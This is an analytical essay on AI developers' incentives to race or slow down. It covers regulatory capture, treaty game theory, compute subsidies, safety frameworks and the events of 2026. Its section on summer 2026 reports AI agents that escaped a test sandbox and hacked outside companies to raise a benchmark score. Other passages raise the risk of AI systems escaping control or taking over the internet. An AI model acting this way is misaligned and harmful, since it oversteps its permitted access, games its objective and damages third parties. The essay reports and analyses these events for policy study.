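In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A company spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered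 it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they already were, and attributed it to business interests. The draft is an example of a developer wanting a common rule while also trying to influence how demanding that rule will be. Anthropic's motives can't be determined from the draft, since a company might also propose a weak bill because it expects a strong one to fail.

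A more common complaint is that the rules would be too demanding for any company except those asking for them. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, asks who would benefit most from Amodei's plan. The general worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation.

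The objection has some force, since compliance costs of $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $68 billion and half from one that earns $100 million. The usual answer is to exempt small developers. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original FRONTIER Act's requirements varied with a developer's size. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the audits. But an exemption leaves a gap if a small developer finds a way to build a dangerous system cheaply.

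Exemptions don't answer every version of the complaint. A rule that delays every developer by the same number of months keeps the leader in front, when a newcomer might have overtaken it without the rule. But a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader and let others catch up, so the effect depends on which models the law covers.

Showing that a company would benefit from a rule it supports also isn't enough, because every developer in a prisoner's dilemma benefits from a rule that stops them all from racing. The better test is whether the rule would help its supporters even if the danger were small, for example by burdening their rivals more than themselves.

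### Developers outside the rule

The size of the tax still matters when some developers are outside the rule, because a leader delayed for longer than its lead falls behind an unregulated rival. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, which limits how large a tax an American law can impose before they lose that lead. Three waits of the full 90 days would take about nine months, although the lead would shrink more slowly if Chinese developers depend on copying American methods. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on exports to China alongside the law.

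A developer can also avoid some mandates by moving abroad. If a law applies to every model sold in a market, moving doesn't help a company that wants to keep selling there. If it applies to training or internal research in a particular country, a company could do that work elsewhere. Moving staff and finding computing power is probably not worthwhile to avoid a few weeks' delay, but it might be to avoid a pause of several years, especially if another government offered to help.

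These problems are the main reason to seek an agreement between states. The most detailed plan for one is *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they advance together. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it.

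The plan tries to change both sides of the enforcement condition. Requiring every developer to publish its research lowers G, because nobody can gain much of a lead by discovering something first, and raises q, because inspectors have a better idea of what to look for. The penalty comes from what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's AI computing power. This is much larger than a fine, and a state can't escape it by leaving the agreement.

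Openness would also help a secret project, which could use everything the public projects had learned and would only have to ignore the limits on speed. Because such a project would start close to the frontier, the agreement depends on finding hidden computing power. Inspectors might miss a fairly small stock of chips.

A ten-year delay is also a very large tax, and the agreement has to last as long as the delay does. If the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 57% chance of surviving the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. If the annual chance is 1%, it has a 90% chance of surviving them. The risk may also rise over time, because better algorithms would let a state that broke the agreement advance faster with the same chips. If alignment is hard because it takes a long time, a treaty needs to be much more durable than if alignment is easy.

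### When no government can enforce the agreement

Countries can refuse to join a treaty, and most treaties let members withdraw. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties can attract many members when the potential gains from cooperation are small, but achieve the least when those gains are largest.

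A simple model of this kind shows why. Each country chooses how much to spend on reducing pollution. The benefits reach every country equally, and each further reduction costs more than the one before. A country outside the treaty considers only its own benefit. Each of the treaty's k members also considers the other members' benefits, so it makes a reduction k times as large as an outsider's.

In suitable units, each of ten countries gets 9.5 without a treaty and 50 if all ten cooperate. If three countries sign, each member gets 11.5 and each outsider gets 15.5, because outsiders benefit from the members' reductions without making the same reductions themselves. A fourth country would get 14 by joining, less than the 15.5 it gets as an outsider, so it stays out. The members could threaten to scale back their own efforts if it doesn't join, but they have no reason to scale back further than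 is in their own interest, since that would hurt them too. No treaty with more than three members is stable, however many countries there are.

| Average payoff per country | 10 countries | 100 countries |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 9.5 | 99.5 |
| Three-member treaty | 14.3 | 105.4 |
| Everyone cooperates | 50 | 5,000 |
| Share of the possible gain that the treaty achieves | 12% | 0.1% |

Barrett also considered the case where each further reduction brings less benefit, which can allow larger treaties. But these treaties add little, because they are possible only when the countries would have done almost as well without one. The gain from cooperating is small if reductions are so cheap that countries make them anyway, or if they are worth so little that even full cooperation would require few of them. The gain is large if reductions are both expensive and valuable. Harder alignment plausibly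 makes restraint both more expensive and more valuable, so Barrett's result is probably the best theoretical support for the fear that coordination fails where it is needed most.

A three-member treaty achieves little if a hundred countries pollute, but it could cover most frontier AI development if only two or three states can do it. When the simple model has only two countries, a treaty between them is stable and achieves the whole gain. However, a state may have more reason to stay out of an AI treaty than a pollution treaty, because it might gain a military or economic lead over the members as well as avoid the cost of complying. The model also leaves out secret violations, since it assumes that members comply while they belong.

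### Montreal and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties show how much the cost of compliance can matter. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target.

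*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares the American incentives to join the two environmental treaties. By the estimates Sunstein used, the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The United States would have gained about $1.3 trillion by limiting ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country had done so. It therefore didn't face a prisoner's dilemma over the ozone layer, since it gained by acting whatever others did. The Kyoto Protocol would have cost it about $325 billion for about $12 billion in benefits, and it did better by staying out even if everyone else complied.

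The treaties also differed in their design. Montreal restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so an outsider lost more as more countries joined. This made the game more like a trust dilemma, in which countries want to join if enough others do. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving. An AI agreement could imitate Montreal by allowing advanced chips to be sold only to members, which would work as long as outsiders couldn't make comparable chips.

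Factors other than cost may also explain the difference. Ozone-destroying chemicals came from a small industry, while greenhouse gases come from almost every part of an economy, and Kyoto set no limits for China or other developing countries. But the cost of compliance affects these factors too. Threats of trade restrictions are credible only if members are willing to carry them out, and a country facing an expensive target is likely to demand more exemptions.

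The cost of complying with the Montreal Protocol also fell as companies developed substitutes for the banned chemicals. The ban itself created a market for them. A mandate for safer AI might do the same for alignment methods, so the alignment tax could turn out to be smaller than developers fear before a law passes. That depends on whether companies can find methods that reduce the tax, and if alignment is hard enough, they may not find them in time.

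### Subsidies instead of penalties

The Montreal Protocol also had a fund that helped developing countries pay for compliance. Governments could similarly pay part of the alignment tax. One obvious way would be to make computing power cheaper for developers, who need it for both safety and capability research. Jensen and colleagues found that this can reduce safety. When developers are identical, cheaper computing improves safety only if an equal increase in spending on both kinds of research raises safety more than it raises the danger that comes with higher performance.

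Their model has three relevant numbers. Alpha (α) is how strongly safety responds to spending on safety, beta (β) is how strongly performance responds to spending on performance, and theta (θ) is how much harder each gain in performance makes it to stay safe. Cheaper computing improves safety if

α > θ × β

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a developer with a 50% chance of avoiding a disaster doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, that chance rises to 54%. If θ is 1.5, it falls to 46%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. A high θ means that alignment gets much harder as systems become more capable. Cheaper computing then makes developers less safe, and a government would do better to make it more expensive.

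A government could instead support particular developers. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, a modest subsidy usually does more for safety if it goes to the leader rather than to a developer that is behind. Subsidizing the more careful developer works reliably only if that developer is much more careful than its rivals. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy may lead a rival to take larger risks to keep up.

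A companion post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, concludes that if a government has to charge one developer more for computing power, it should usually charge the more careful one, because that developer will protect its safety spending and cut performance instead. The post's author finds this surprising. The paper's advice differs partly because it defines a careful developer as one that thinks safety is harder to achieve, while the post defines it as one that thinks it would lose more in a disaster. A government would struggle to tell which definition fits a real company, so neither result is a good basis for choosing whom to support.

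The summary suggests that it would probably be much better to make the subsidy depend on behavior, for example by giving a discount on computing power to developers that pass a safety audit. If the audit catches an evader with probability q and the discount is worth Z, an evader loses q × Z on average, so the developer complies if

q × Z > G

This is the enforcement condition with a reward in place of the penalty. A reward can attract a developer or country that no regulator could punish, but it has to grow with the tax just as a penalty does. In the earlier example, with an audit that catches half of evaders, the discount would have to be worth more than 52 to each developer to secure the twelve-month measure, and the government would have to give it to every developer that passed.

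Paying for alignment research can reduce the alignment tax. If a publicly funded method cut the twelve-month measure to three months and made systems just as safe, the reward or penalty needed would fall from 52 to 2. Developers not covered by the rule could also use the method, and they would give up less than with the twelve-month measure.

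## What developers have done as calls to slow down grew

No American law limited the pace of AI development in 2025 or 2026, so any restraint by developers was voluntary. Their record is only a small test of the four-step argument because it covers a handful of companies and less than two years.

### Safety frameworks with exceptions

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe what they will do when their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. By the spring of 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made some of these promises depend on what their rivals do.

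In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

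The check on overall risk is easier to pass for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. But if two systems each have an independent 10% chance of escaping their developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%.

Anthropic had made the firmest promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dates from September 2023, and the October 2024 version still included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote in the May 2025 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

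In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the most demanding measures into recommendations for the industry and stated that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its reasoning closely follows the four-step argument. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

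The new policy still contains some promises to delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead |
| All its close competitors can make that argument | Delay until it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
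| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The promise to delay while in the lead resembles the behavior of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which takes only as much safety as its lead allows when enmity is at its maximum. The promise to match careful competitors is what a developer would offer in a trust dilemma, but it requires strong evidence about every one of them. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be only 41%. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, where restraint should fail according to the four-step argument. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in such cases too, and in version 3.4 (2026), from July, it said it "would strongly consider" doing so.

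These promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is close to this doubling, but it covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy's threshold is for capabilities as a whole. Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the threshold, so the bias against costly bad news could affect the decision.

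The 2026 rewrite is probably the best evidence for the four-step argument. Anthropic made its promise when the burden of keeping it was distant, then withdrew it as that burden came nearer, citing competition. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. One of the measures that became a recommendation was a demanding standard of security against model theft, so the rewrite concerns expensive precautions in general and isn't evidence that alignment itself had become more expensive.

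### The summer of 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

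A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement had more than 1,100 signatures at first, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by August 2.

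The statement called for the ability to slow down later without committing any company to slowing down now. OpenAI endorsed it in similar terms, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Even so, a statement that requires nothing of its signers can help in a trust dilemma. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. With the 50% threshold from the first trust dilemma, a developer would change its choice if the signatures raised its estimate of the chance that its rival would hold back from 40% to 60%, but in a prisoner's dilemma its choice would stay the same. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

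On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model's development, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On August 18, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which described new security, monitoring and alignment work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. If this was the pause Altman had described by July 30, it lasted at least 19 days.

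The new monitoring also increased computing use by about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that increase applied to everything OpenAI did and the company could not get more chips, it would have about a sixth less computing for other work. In Gan's model, progress rises with the square root of research computing, so the monitoring would slow a developer by about 9%, or roughly one month per year. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, a developer would accept a one-month delay without any agreement.

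On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its release. By December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available, so the slowdown delayed OpenAI by months at most.

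The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In late September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking other companies. If that is right, OpenAI slowed down when the danger became public, although some of its staff had seen it earlier.

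### Amodei's essay and the autumn

In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for developers to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about that summer. The other was that a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

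Amodei also explained in the essay why a month of delay, in Gan's terms, had become more valuable. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers ahead. Current models, he wrote, were an "almost endless gold mine of insight," so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Developers would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
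- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Only the use of evaluators was unconditional, and it took little time. The limits on progress, which could cause much longer delays, depended on other companies. Amodei presented this condition as a benefit, saying coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A company would want such coordination whether it saw itself in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

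Altman and Elon Musk had backed the call by September 12, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported it too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Anthropic was winning the race and that an equal delay would help keep it in front. A company that is behind has less to gain from such a delay, so support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis is a little more informative than the essay itself.

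Karpf agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but did not trust the industry to restrain itself. Karpf (2026) noted in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the evaluators, have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

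Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law, so an agreement to slow down could need the government's permission. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse." That is a reasonable suspicion in principle, because companies can profit from limiting competition even if there is no danger. Their suspicion would be less convincing if the companies asked for limits that an outside body could set and enforce against them.

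Some employees resigned, giving up more than their employers did. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

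People who resign over a danger probably believe it is real, but their departure may make the company less cautious. Suppose five advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 50%, an average of 26%. If the two most worried resign, the average among the rest falls to 15%, even though the systems are no safer. But resignations can also alert the public and lawmakers, who can penalize the company in ways the advisers could not.

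### The White House Accord and after

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing," as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

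The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The companies could honor all of it and still race, so their compliance wouldn't show whether they would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice. Amodei called the Accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

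On the same day, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent, but Altman also said that the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions." The delay could reduce pressure from investors, but it wouldn't slow research if the money came from elsewhere, and Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time.

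Developers showed small signs of further restraint by December. After Amodei's November plan, Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait before a new model could help build the next. OpenAI, in a post by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal did not specify the thresholds or what a developer would have to do to pass them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the site ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI described its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also decided to publish changes in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. That would give rivals a better view of its progress, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests can make pacing easier to sustain.

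### Two readings of the record

One reading is that developers responded to visible danger as models of shared danger predict. They saw what their systems could do, and several offered to slow down. The timing of OpenAI's pause supports this reading. Pausing would have set the company back about as much in June as in August, so the setback alone doesn't explain why it waited until after the hacking. The main difference was that the danger had become obvious.

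The other reading is that developers accepted measures that burdened them little and made the more burdensome ones depend on what their rivals did, as the four-step argument predicts. The estimates of burden below are rough, but they show this pattern.

| Measure | What the developer gives up | Depends on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training | Probably weeks | No |
| OpenAI's extra monitoring | About 20% more computing | No |
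| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Some secrecy and staff time | No |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model to build the next | Up to 14 days per model | No |
| White House Accord | Controls and audits | Six companies signed together |
| Anthropic's delay until it can show that risk is contained | Possibly months or years | Yes |
| Amodei's limits on the pace of progress | Perhaps a year or two | Yes |

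The pattern fits the four-step argument well, but it does not refute the reply from visible danger, because a developer in a trust dilemma also refuses to hold back alone. The two readings differ on whether a developer would cheat once its rivals held back.

Willingness to be inspected is better evidence of a developer's honesty than willingness to sign a statement. An honest developer loses little by letting evaluators in, while one that planned to race in secret would lose its chance to do so. Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's perplexity figures provide some evidence of this kind, but it would be stronger if the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's permission.

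A long delay that actually set a company back would be even stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to make large sacrifices for safety. If a willing developer has a 90% chance of publicly supporting a slowdown and an unwilling one has an 80% chance, its support raises the probability that it is willing only from 50% to 53%. If a willing developer has a 30% chance of pausing alone for six months and an unwilling one has a 3% chance, such a pause raises the probability to 91%. The absence of a pause would lower it only to 42%, because even a willing developer might have had no good reason to stop yet. This illustrates why the calls of 2026 are weak evidence of what developers would do if slowing down required larger sacrifices, and why the lack of a long pause doesn't settle the matter either.

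OpenAI's pause falls between these cases. OpenAI did delay, and no rival had agreed to do the same. But the pause followed an accident in its own systems, which had exposed it to angry customers, lawsuits and regulators. A company might stop to deal with those problems and still press ahead despite a danger that had not yet caused it trouble. Restraint by a developer that had suffered no accident would be stronger evidence that developers will slow down for safety, especially if that developer kept waiting after a close rival released a stronger model.

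Companies' responses to laws that carry real penalties would also be useful evidence. A developer that wants mutual restraint would probably accept enforceable limits, even if it argued about the details, while one that only wants to look careful would probably support the principle and oppose the enforcement. Anthropic's policy could provide another test. If the company had a highly capable model and a clear lead, the policy would require it to delay until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained, and it could no longer point to a rival about to overtake it.
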